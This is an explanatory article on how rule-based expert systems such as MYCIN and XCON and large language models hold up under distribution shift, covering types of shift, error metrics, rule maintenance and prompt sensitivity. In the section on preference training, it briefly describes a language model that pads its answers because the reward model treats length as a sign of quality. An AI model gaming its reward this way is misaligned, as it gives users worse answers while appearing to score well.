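# Robustness of large language models and rule-based systems under distribution shift

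## Rule-based systems, language models and distribution shift

A rule-based system is a computer program that produces outputs by applying explicit rules that people wrote. The best-known examples are the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which gave specialist advice in one field, for example on which antibiotic to choose. The term "expert system" has gone out of fashion, but companies still use the technique for much of their business logic. A large language model, or language model for short, is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then to follow instructions, without writing explicit rules for its answers.

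Developers build rule-based systems and language models under one set of conditions, and people use them under others. For example, fraudsters change their methods, a disease spreads, a legislature amends a law, or a customer writes in dialect. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, and a system is robust if it keeps working despite it. Hand-written rules and learned behaviour fail in different ways, so which is more robust depends on what has changed.

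### Rules, knowledge bases and inference engines

The basic unit of a rule-based system is a conditional statement, or rule. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984), which discusses the medical expert system MYCIN, gives the general form: if the evidence supports both A and B, then infer that it supports C. The if-part is the rule's premise and the then-part is its action. A rule-based system has two main components. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine applies those rules to a case. The engine contains nothing about the subject, so a bank and a hospital could run different rules on the same engine.

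Suppose a bank writes three rules for card purchases:

1. If the purchase is abroad and the customer has filed no travel notice, then the location is unexpected.
2. If the location is unexpected and the amount is over £500, then the purchase is suspicious.
3. If the purchase is suspicious, then hold the payment.

A customer who lives in Leeds has filed no travel notice, and someone uses the customer's card to buy an £800 camera in Lisbon. In forward chaining, the engine starts from these facts. They satisfy the premise of rule 1, so the engine adds the fact that the location is unexpected. This fact and the £800 price satisfy rule 2, so the engine adds that the purchase is suspicious. Rule 3 then holds the payment. No other rule applies, so the engine stops.

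Backward chaining starts from the goal, which here is to decide whether the bank should hold the payment. Only rule 3 leads to that action, and it requires a suspicious purchase. Rule 2 can establish suspicion, given an unexpected location and an amount over £500. Rule 1 can establish the unexpected location, given a foreign purchase and no travel notice. No rule concludes anything about travel notices or amounts, so the engine looks those up in the bank's records or prompts a clerk for them. With these facts, the engine holds the payment, as before. The logic is the same in both directions, but backward chaining collects only the facts that bear on the goal, which suits a consultation where each fact takes somebody time to provide.

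An auditor can see exactly which rules produced the decision. The engine also applies the rules as written, so it approves the purchase of the same camera at £499 even if the bank's fraud officers would have found it suspicious.

### How developers train a language model and how people prompt it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters, often many billions of numbers, so that it assigns high probability to each next token in a very large body of text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities, p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2), and so on, and training raises this product across the corpus. Grammar, facts, document formats and common patterns of argument make the next token easier to predict, so the network comes to reflect them without anyone listing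 them.

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may produce a second question, because questions often come in lists. Developers therefore train it on example instructions with good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then on preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the classical method for training on preferences. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r, such that the probability of a rater preferring response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives a probability near 0 or 1. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from its fine-tuned behaviour.

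This last step creates a distribution shift within training. The raters judged responses from one version of the model, and the more developers optimize for high scores, the more the model produces responses unlike any that a rater has judged. In Zhao's example, raters often prefer a detailed answer because the short one leaves out an important qualification. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the language model then pads its answers.

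After training, the model's parameters stay fixed, and it responds to a prompt by generating text token by token. The prompt can contain instructions, documents or a few worked examples. Zhao compares these examples to a tiny dataset from the new task. They can convey a labelling convention or a local rule, but if they are ambiguous or unrepresentative, they can convey the wrong one. If the bank pasted its three rules into a prompt and described the Lisbon purchase, a current model would very probably answer that the payment should be stopped. But it would produce that answer by generating likely text, and no separate engine guarantees that it would apply rule 2 at £501 and not at £499.

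### Three kinds of shift

In the standard notation, each case is a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y the correct output. P(x, y) is the probability distribution of these pairs under the conditions in which developers built the system, and Q(x, y) is their distribution in use. New cases are in-distribution if P and Q are the same, while a difference between P and Q is a distribution shift and makes cases from Q out-of-distribution. Either distribution can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), and the main types of shift differ in which factor changes.

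In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from P(x) to Q(x), while the right answer for any given input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, where a cartoon cat still counts as a cat. Such shifts can be hard to detect from the training data alone. The same textbook describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and used students as healthy controls, because blood from healthy older men was hard to get. It would have been easy to tell the two groups apart with near-perfect accuracy, but they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else, and sick and healthy patients in real use would not have differed in those ways.

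Label shift is a change in how common each class is, from P(y) to Q(y), while the cases within each class look the same as before. During a flu epidemic, more of the patients in a doctor's waiting room have flu, but those with flu have the same symptoms as in summer. It is also called prior probability shift.

Concept shift changes the right answer for the same input, so P(y | x) becomes Q(y | x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting newspaper articles into local and world news, where the correct label for an identical article depends on where the newspaper is. Definitions differ on whether the inputs can change too. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) holds the distribution of inputs fixed. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), let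 it change, and they include the arrival of a class absent from training, such as a fox shown to the program that sorts cats and dogs. The broader definition is more practical because a new law or product usually changes both the inputs and the right answers.

No system can withstand every possible shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats". The pictures don't change, so nothing in the inputs would reveal the shift. Zhao proves a less fanciful version. If a region A of possible inputs never occurs under P but does occur under Q, there can be two worlds with the same correct answers outside A and opposite ones inside it. Data from P look the same in both worlds, so a learner with only those data must behave the same way in both and be wrong on A in at least one.

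The proof covers only learners whose sole evidence is a sample from P, so it does not show that rules are better. A fraud officer can use other knowledge of a country to write a sensible rule for it, even if no customer has ever shopped there. A language model's corpus may also describe that country. The theorem does not establish which system has better information about A.

### What the training distribution is for each system

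Using this notation requires knowing what P is. A rule-based system has no training sample in the statistical sense, but its intended scope and its development cases can serve in place of one. The intended scope is the set of cases that the authors meant the rules to cover. A bank's rules, for example, might be meant for card purchases by private customers. The development cases are the ones that the authors worked with while they wrote and corrected the rules. The physicians on the MYCIN project, for instance, could see at each meeting what followed from the rules they had just stated. A case can be within the scope without resembling any development case, as with a purchase through a payment app that appeared last year. A company's purchase of machinery is outside the bank's scope. Authors may leave part of the scope unstated, but they can in principle write it down, and a user can check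 a new case against it.

For a language model, P could be the distribution of the pretraining corpus, the instruction examples, the preference data or, arguably, the examples in the prompt. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test generalisation in language processing, therefore gives pretraining, training and test data separate distributions. An input can differ from the fine-tuning examples but closely resemble the pretraining data. Broad pretraining is an advantage because it makes many subjects less unusual for the model than they would be for a narrow system. But it also makes robustness harder to measure. Zhao notes that a model can look robust on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

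Outsiders can seldom check this, because most developers disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish about their models. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index changed its criteria and added companies between the two editions, which may account for some of the fall, but several companies also stopped publishing information they had published before.

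The European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. Seven months later, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries to assess, mostly from open-source teams and none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Compliance may improve, because the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that such disclosures still leave out the practices and reasoning behind a dataset. A summary of sources would also rarely settle whether a particular test question, or a close copy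 of it, was in the corpus.

Some researchers avoid this problem by training a small model on data they control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses simple stories generated by OpenAI's GPT-4, so they should contain no typos. A model trained only on these stories, character by character, has seen practically no typos. The experimenters can then put one typo in each of a chosen share of the words, such as 10% or 50%, and know both that the input is new and how far it has shifted from the training data. The drawback is that this is a toy model. For a commercial model, researchers usually have to make an educated guess about whether an input is out-of-distribution, and that guess is safest for private records or text written after the training data ended.

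### Counting errors

Many of the systems compared here flag problems such as fraud, disease or harmful messages. For example, a bank might check its fraud rules against 10,000 purchases, 100 of which are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 80 out of 278, or 29%. Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Accuracy is the share of all purchases that the system classifies correctly, here nearly 98%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

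Which metric matters most depends on the consequences of each kind of error. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a filter that selects videos safe for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The video filter needs high precision, because selecting one harmful video is worse than rejecting many harmless ones. A shop may accept many false alarms in exchange for high recall.

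The measures also respond differently to shift. If fraud becomes ten times rarer, so that only 10 purchases in 10,000 are fraudulent, but frauds and honest purchases otherwise look the same as before, the change is pure label shift. The rules still catch 80% of frauds and flag 2% of honest purchases, but only 8 of the roughly 208 flagged purchases are now frauds, so precision drops from 29% to about 4%. In general, precision equals πr / (πr + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of real cases, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, so it changes with π even when the system treats every case as before. Testing one system where real cases are common and another where they are rare can therefore produce a large gap in precision even if both systems have the same recall and false-positive rate.

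The bank's rules were therefore robust to that change when measured by recall, but not when measured by precision. Roughly, a system is robust if it maintains its performance as conditions change. A claim of robustness must specify both the performance and the change, which Tamponi and colleagues call "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The system must also have some performance to maintain, since a program that never flags anything has zero recall under every shift. The exact definition is disputed. A technical report adopted by the EU's standards bodies describes robustness as maintaining the level of performance under any circumstances, which no system could do if any change at all is allowed. Other definitions require only stability under small changes to the input, or use the worst result within a specified set of conditions, and they can rank the same two systems differently.

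## How rule-based systems handle inputs their authors did not foresee

What a rule-based system does with a new input depends on which rules the input matches. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on how the MYCIN team built its rules, reproduces one of them. The rule applies if a laboratory has found a rod-shaped, anaerobic bacterium in the patient's blood, the bacterium is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory stain), and it entered the body through the gut. MYCIN then concludes, with a certainty of 0.9 out of 1, that the organism is a bacteroides, a common gut bacterium.

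If the patient has a bacteroides infection and the physician enters those findings, MYCIN's rule for bacteroides matches. If the laboratory describes the organism with a term that appears in no rule, no rule matches and MYCIN draws no conclusion about it. But if the patient is infected with a newly discovered species that is also an anaerobic, gram-negative rod and also enters through the gut, the same rule matches, because nothing in its premise excludes the new species. MYCIN then reports bacteroides with the same certainty of 0.9. A physician would notice a missing conclusion but could not tell that this one is wrong.

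*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes two real failures of MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections. MYCIN was finished before physicians understood Legionnaires' disease and its bacterium. When a user entered a new bacterium of this sort, the program printed "unrecognized response". When a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before that from the fluid lost through the damaged intestines.

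MYCIN's rules went straight from findings to treatments without predicting what would happen to the patient. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of treatment, but the program contained only their conclusions. A program that reasoned from causes might have predicted the fluid loss. But Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) wrote in *Expert Systems* that such programs were usually too slow for practical use because they took very small steps towards solving big problems.

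McCarthy expected that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. The specialists he asked about selling MYCIN to doctors disagreed. Some would have accepted it if someone kept its database up to date, which would address failures like the one on new bacteria. Others thought it suitable only for experiments because it did not indicate its limits. McCarthy's definition of brittleness covers both complaints. He called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not detect their own limitations.

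A rule-based system can fail on a combination of facts that it handles well separately. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN project's book, reports that McCarthy tried to make the program fail by entering a culture of amniotic fluid from a male patient, and MYCIN accepted it. The rules included the inference that a male patient is not pregnant, but evidently none of them connected amniotic fluid with pregnancy.

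### Coverage and default answers

Coverage is the share of inputs to which a system gives an answer. If an unanswered input counts as not correct, then

share correct = coverage × accuracy on covered inputs.

Suppose a clinic has a rule-based program that reads laboratory results and reports whether a patient has a certain infection. It answers 95% of cases and is right in 98% of those, so the share correct is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. Then the laboratory changes its equipment and a new strain of the infection arrives. Coverage falls to 0.60 and accuracy on covered cases to 0.95. The program is now right in 57% of cases, wrong in 3% and silent in 40%. Per 1,000 patients, the numbers are:

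| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 931 | 19 | 50 |
| After the change | 570 | 30 | 400 |
| After the change, with "negative" as the default | 890 | 110 | 0 |

Almost all of the loss comes from reduced coverage. If accuracy had stayed at 98%, the program would still have been right for only 588 patients. The clinic can see the loss of coverage immediately by counting unanswered cases. Staff would have to compare the program's answers with another test to discover that the error rate among those answers has risen from 2% to 5%, unless a separate warning system flags unfamiliar cases.

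The last row of the table shows the results when the programmers make the program report "negative" whenever no rule matches, assuming that 80 of the 400 patients the program had left unanswered are infected. The share correct rises from 57% to 89%, but those 80 infected patients now receive a negative result that looks the same as one produced by a rule. The number of unanswered cases, which would have alerted the clinic, falls to zero.

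If a system returns a default answer when no rule matches, the share of inputs it gets right is c × a + (1 − c) × d, where c is the share of inputs that match a rule, a is the accuracy on those inputs, and d is the share of the remaining inputs for which the default is right. If the default is "negative", d depends on how common the infection is. The same default could therefore be nearly harmless in an ordinary month and dangerous in an epidemic, even if c stayed the same.

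Some defaults are unavoidable. The bank described earlier must either hold a payment or let it through, and it lets through whatever its three rules do not catch. It could still record whether a rule or the default decided each payment, so that gaps in the rules stay visible.

Defaults can also enter through the facts. The bank's first rule applies if the customer has filed no travel notice, and the engine treats a notice as absent if it finds no record of one. *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of McCarthy's lecture, discusses this practice, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. The practice keeps a database small because nobody has to record negative facts such as that camels cannot fly. But if the bank loses a notice, the engine treats the customer as never having filed one.

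### MYCIN's results against physicians

Within its intended scope, MYCIN did very well. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on choosing drugs for meningitis before the laboratory had identified the cause. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial ones. The team did not modify the program for the test and gave it only the information in written case summaries.

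Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same case summaries, with no time limit and any reference books they wanted. With MYCIN's advice and the treatment the patients had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

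| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where most raters accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable cause (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5–62.5%, mean 55.5% | 3–5 | 0–1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

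The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant as a group (p < 0.01). But MYCIN received only two more acceptable ratings than the best faculty specialist, 52 to 50 out of 80, so we can safely conclude only that it performed at the level of specialists. The raters also disagreed with one another. For one case, MYCIN and four of the raters prescribed penicillin, while the other four raters rejected that choice because they wanted a second drug as well. The hospital's own doctors had missed no treatable cause either, but often because they prescribed several broad-spectrum drugs at once. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

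All ten patients had meningitis, the disease the rules were written for. The cases were hard and new to the program, so the test is good evidence that the rules worked beyond the cases used to develop them. It provides no evidence about patients outside the intended scope, such as the one with cholera.

MYCIN could also cope with incomplete inputs. In one case, purpura, a rash-like discoloration of the skin, was an important clue to meningococcal meningitis. Yu and colleagues note that MYCIN would have treated for that disease even if the examining doctor had missed the purpura, because the patient's age and spinal fluid were also evidence for it. The team had deliberately written overlapping rules.

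Having several rules for the same conclusion made MYCIN less sensitive to missing findings but could inflate the combined certainty factor. The program combined two positive factors x and y as x + y(1 − x), and it stopped pursuing a possibility whose total did not exceed 0.2. Two rules with factors of 0.6 each therefore give 0.84. If one finding is missing, the other rule still gives 0.6, well above the threshold. But if both rules rest on effectively the same evidence, the program counts it twice and 0.84 is too high. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes the team's remedies, such as grouping related findings in one rule, as "not entirely satisfactory".

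No hospital ever used MYCIN on its wards, and the team stopped developing its infectious-disease rules in 1978. The reasons were that physicians had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions per consultation, the program needed an expensive computer, and it covered only a few kinds of infection. The quality of its advice had little to do with either outcome.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

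Widening the scope of such a program means writing more rules, which turned out to be slow. The Stanford group had met the problem in the 1960s with DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of molecules. *Knowledge Engineering* recounts that DENDRAL's programmers had put the atomic weight of carbon in the program's code, and had to rewrite the code whenever a test case contained an element they had left out. Moving such facts into a separate knowledge base made them easy to change. The hard part was then getting the right knowledge out of experts, a problem that became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

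Experts can treat patients without being able to state a complete set of rules for doing so. MYCIN's developers therefore relied on a knowledge engineer, a programmer who interviewed the expert and translated the answers into rules. The engineer knew much less about medicine than the expert, so misunderstandings were common. In each round, the expert proposed a rule, the engineer entered it and reran old cases to check that nothing had broken, and the expert then tried new cases until the system got one wrong. First versions of rules were often too general, and this was easiest to discover by running a case that the rule got wrong. This process therefore fixed the system for the kinds of cases that somebody had thought to try.

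The MYCIN team had hoped that experts could add each rule without looking at the others, but they often could not. Experts needed to see the weights of similar findings to decide how much weight a new one deserved, and they sometimes had to understand how the engine would use the rule. They also disagreed or used different concepts. The best solution the team found was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the knowledge base consistent. By the end, MYCIN had about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts for a small part of medicine.

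Most useful rules also have exceptions. McCarthy's example is the rule that birds can fly, which fails for penguins, ostriches and birds that have lost certain feathers. People may keep finding more exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions. Logicians have developed ways to add an exception without rewriting the general rule, but someone still has to think of the exception. Many engines use a simpler method and give priority to the more specific rule when two match. This makes exceptions easy to add, but each one changes when the general rule applies, so a rule's meaning comes to depend on other rules that its author may never have seen.

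### XCON and the cost of keeping rules current

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) documented this growth in a system that it used every day. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, and many orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. The expert system, first called R1 and later XCON, completed each order and laid out the components, about 90 in a typical computer.

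*R1: The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how McDermott built R1. By April 1979 he had a prototype with about 250 rules that could configure simple orders. He guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, so the special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. DEC then tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts found 12 mistakes in the output, and McDermott corrected the rules after each batch of ten orders. All the mistakes were easy to fix, and all but two concerned finer details than DEC's human configurers worked out. The experts judged that R1 would probably do better than people, because people's attention lapses.

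The number of rules kept growing after the system entered service in 1980. Polit, who worked at DEC, reports in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that the company's engineers needed about a year and much help from McDermott's university to take over maintenance. There were about 1,000 rules at that point. The number then rose to 2,500, partly because DEC extended the system to more computers. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), Soloway, Bachant and Jensen put it at 6,200, with about half of the rules changing every year, or about 12 every working day. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate by DEC, that 40–50% of the system's product knowledge changed annually.

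XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987, but it was becoming harder to change. DEC was rewriting it in a new rule language meant to make maintenance easier. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system and warned that a system without updates would quickly become obsolete.

XCON therefore shows that a rule-based system can survive change. The products changed constantly, which altered both the orders and the correct configurations, and the system kept up because people rewrote it. DEC designed the new products itself, so it could know about a change before the first order arrived. Most users of rule-based systems lack this advantage. For example, banks and hospitals get no such notice of new kinds of fraud or new bacteria. Automatic repair, which researchers have tried for driving rules, could reduce the delay in updating rules, but a person or program still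 has to detect the failure first.

### Cyc and the attempt to encode common sense

If brittleness comes from missing common sense, one remedy is to write the common sense down. McCarthy favoured this in principle but doubted that rules like MYCIN's could express it. His example is the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or predict that a dog will bark when an intruder steps on gravel. A MYCIN-style rule encodes a fact only as part of one procedure, so each of these uses might need its own rule.

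The largest attempt was Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. Its staff wrote down facts too obvious for an expert to mention, such as that people who die stay dead, or that you cannot pick something up unless you are near it. Unlike MYCIN's rules, these were general statements that Cyc could use in many different inferences. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2022) reports that Cyc eventually held millions of pieces of knowledge and, by 2019, more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. It could draw complex conclusions, for example about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*.

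Brachman and Levesque nevertheless conclude that neither Cyc nor related projects produced a robust system that regularly showed common sense. They agree that expert systems failed on unusual cases partly because they lacked obvious facts, so they consider Cyc well motivated. But they object that having a fact is different from using it at the right moment. In Lenat's Shakespeare example, a person chose the question and decided what the system should do with it. A system acting in the world would have to detect by itself that something was unusual, pick the relevant facts out of millions, and determine when to give up.

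In the cholera case, adding the fact that severe fluid loss can kill would not have changed MYCIN's advice unless the program also had a reason to consider fluid loss when it recommended an antibiotic. A programmer could add a rule for this, but only after thinking of the problem. Millions of entries did not give Cyc the general robustness its builders wanted. Brachman and Levesque's assessment is a judgement on decades of research rather than the result of a controlled test, and it leaves open whether a larger or better organised Cyc would have done better.

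### What rules guarantee

Some properties of hand-written rules apply to every input, including inputs nobody foresaw. For example, the same input always produces the same output, as long as the rules have not changed and the engine makes no random choices. If the bank's rules hold a payment today, they will hold an identical one tomorrow. DEC updated its rules frequently, so this was true there only between updates.

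A rule-based system also guarantees the same output for any two inputs that match on every feature its rules test, however much they differ otherwise. The bank's rules test only the country of purchase, the amount and whether the customer filed a travel notice. If the bank gained a million customers with unfamiliar names, or shops started describing their goods in a new style, no decision would change as long as those three values stayed the same.

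A rule-based system's output does not depend on features its authors left out of the rules. This protects the system when changes in those features are irrelevant, but can cause errors when they are relevant. If fraudsters move to purchases under £500 at a particular chain of shops, the bank's rules will not take the name of the chain into account. In the cholera case, MYCIN's output did not depend on how much fluid the patient was losing.

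The guarantee also applies only after someone has encoded the real situation as φ(x). MYCIN asked the questions and accepted only single words or standard phrases as answers, so the physician had to fit an unusual patient into the available terms. When the team experimented with written descriptions of patients, most of the facts the program extracted were correct, but it missed many others. Some of MYCIN's apparent robustness to varied patients therefore came from the physicians who described those patients in its terms.

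Because the rules are explicit, a program can also check them for gaps and contradictions before anyone uses the system. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes such a program for ONCOCIN, a system that advised on chemotherapy at Stanford. The program groups the rules that set the same value, such as the dose of one drug, and lists every combination of the conditions they mention. It then looks for combinations where two rules give different answers (conflict), two rules give the same answer (redundancy), one rule only adds conditions to another (subsumption) or no rule applies.

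In the worked example, the dose of a cancer drug depends on three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts are high enough for a full dose, whether this is the first cycle of treatment, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. Each condition is either true or false, so there are eight combinations. The checker found a pair of redundant rules, one combination where two rules set different doses, and two combinations where no rule applied. Both combinations without a rule involved patients with low blood counts, who needed a reduced dose.

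The example also contains a default rule, which the engine tries only if the ordinary rules fail. The rule applies only to patients with adequate blood counts. Without that condition, it would also have supplied a standard dose in the two missing combinations, and the checker would presumably have reported no gap.

The checker found real omissions while the team was building ONCOCIN, including rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program, CHECK, that also finds rules that refer to each other in a circle and conditions that nothing can satisfy. An expert still has to review the results of such tools, because some "missing" combinations are impossible, such as a pregnant man, and some redundancy is deliberate. The number of combinations also doubles with each added yes-or-no condition,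 so 20 conditions give more than a million.

A checker of this kind builds its table from conditions that already appear in the rules. It can detect that no rule sets a dose for patients with low blood counts in their first cycle, but it could not have detected that MYCIN needed a rule about fluid loss in cholera if no existing rule mentioned fluid loss. The MYCIN team concluded that such analysis was useful but insufficient, and that the best test of a knowledge base was to run it on cases. Suwa and colleagues warned that even hundreds of cases could rarely guarantee that no errors remained.

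## How language models handle inputs unlike their training data

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token after any text, so it can answer any prompt. It often guesses where a rule-based system would give no answer because the input doesn't satisfy the premises of any rule. Its coverage is therefore close to 100% unless developers train it to decline, but the accuracy of its answers changes as prompts move away from the training data.

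### What broad pretraining helps with, and what it doesn't

If a customer writes to the bank that "some toerag in Lisbon has had my card away", a program that searches messages for "stolen" or "fraud" will find neither word. A language model would very probably recognise a report of theft, because its training data contains accounts of theft in many styles and similar text tends to follow all of them. The model predicts that text better if it represents the different wordings in similar ways. The same applies to differences in topic and format.

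Some early evidence came from images. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compares CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a wide range of images and text, with a standard image classifier. Both scored 76% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CLIP scored 6 points higher than the classifier on a newer set of similar photographs and 35 points higher on sketches. The review also cites studies in which pretraining helped with new topics in text and with unseen language pairs.

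Training rewards any pattern that predicts the training data, including patterns that don't hold elsewhere. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence contradicts another. The contradictory pairs often contain negation words like "not", so a model can score well by looking for those words.

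The survey also includes a small statistical model that shows why a learner would pick up such a cue. Let a be the information that really determines the answer y, and c a surface cue:

y = a + noise of variance E²

c = y + noise of variance 1

E differs between environments. If E is 3 in the training data, the best linear formula for predicting y is 0.1a + 0.9c, which has a mean squared error of 0.9. A formula that used only a would have an error of 9. If E then falls to 0.3, the formula that includes the cue c has an error of about 0.81, and the one that uses only a has an error of 0.09. Using the cue therefore cut the error by a factor of ten in training but made it nine times larger after the shift, and the training data contained no evidence against using it.

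Language models can rely on surface cues even when they seem to follow instructions. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Webson and Pavlick in which models performed well even when the instructions were nonsense.

Language models are also weaker where the training corpus has few examples, as with languages that have little written text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that large-scale pretraining has generally improved robustness, but that long inputs and conversations with many turns are still difficult. In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so an early misunderstanding affects every later input.

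### New users and new facts

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested what happens when a model's users change. They took prompts that people had sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 and sorted them by month, type of user and location. They then fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one set of users and the replies those users had received. For comparison, they fine-tuned copies of the same models on data from the users in the test. GPT-4o judged which version of each model gave the better reply to each test prompt.

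| What differed from the training data | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Later months | 44% | 37% |
| Different type of user | 87% | 2% |
| Different location | 88% | 1% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the average share of comparisons lost, not a 73% drop in accuracy.

The results for types of user can't be due to some groups having better training data, because each group served as both the training group and the test group. The gap over time is probably smaller because the two models shared the data from the early months. Language may account for part of the location gap. Seegmiller and Preum kept only prompts labelled as English, but one of their representative prompts from Paris is in French.

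The size of the shift poorly predicted how much performance fell. On the study's main measure of similarity, prompts differed slightly less between types of user than between months, yet the models lost twice as many comparisons when the type of user changed. Increasing model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters made little difference. All of these models had learned to follow instructions from one narrow set of prompts, while commercial assistants learn from much broader data, so the study is most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on data from its current customers and then gains new ones.

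Facts can also change after a model is trained. Every language model has a training cut-off, the date its training data end. If a country elects a new prime minister after that date, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes while the question stays the same, which is concept shift. The model's parameters are fixed, so it will tend to name the previous prime minister. The bank can raise the limit in its second rule by editing one number, but a language model does not store such a fact in a single place.

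The usual remedy is to put newer documents or search results in the prompt so that the model can read the answer instead of recalling it, but this doesn't remove the problem entirely. Seegmiller and Preum cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which reading comprehension fell by up to 70% as passages diverged from the pretraining data. Seegmiller and Preum's own comparison across months concerns changes in what people asked, so it provides little evidence about how models handle new facts.

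### Sensitivity to prompt format

Changing a prompt's format can change the answer even if the meaning stays the same. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-2-70B-chat, an older open model, scored 9% with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites differences of up to 76 points from changes in spacing, separators and capital letters alone.

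Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Some tests accept only an exact string, so a model that writes "the second option" instead of "B" gets no credit. Others ignore the reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded templates, and used another language model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

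On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates under the old scoring and 0.005 under the new. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings from different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On GPQA Diamond, a harder benchmark, the correlation for the same models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

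People also checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. This supports the main argument, but the template still changed whether the answer was right for 27% of questions, and for 48% on GPQA Diamond. Gains and losses can cancel out in the average, so the score can stay stable while individual answers change, which matters to a customer who asks a question only once.

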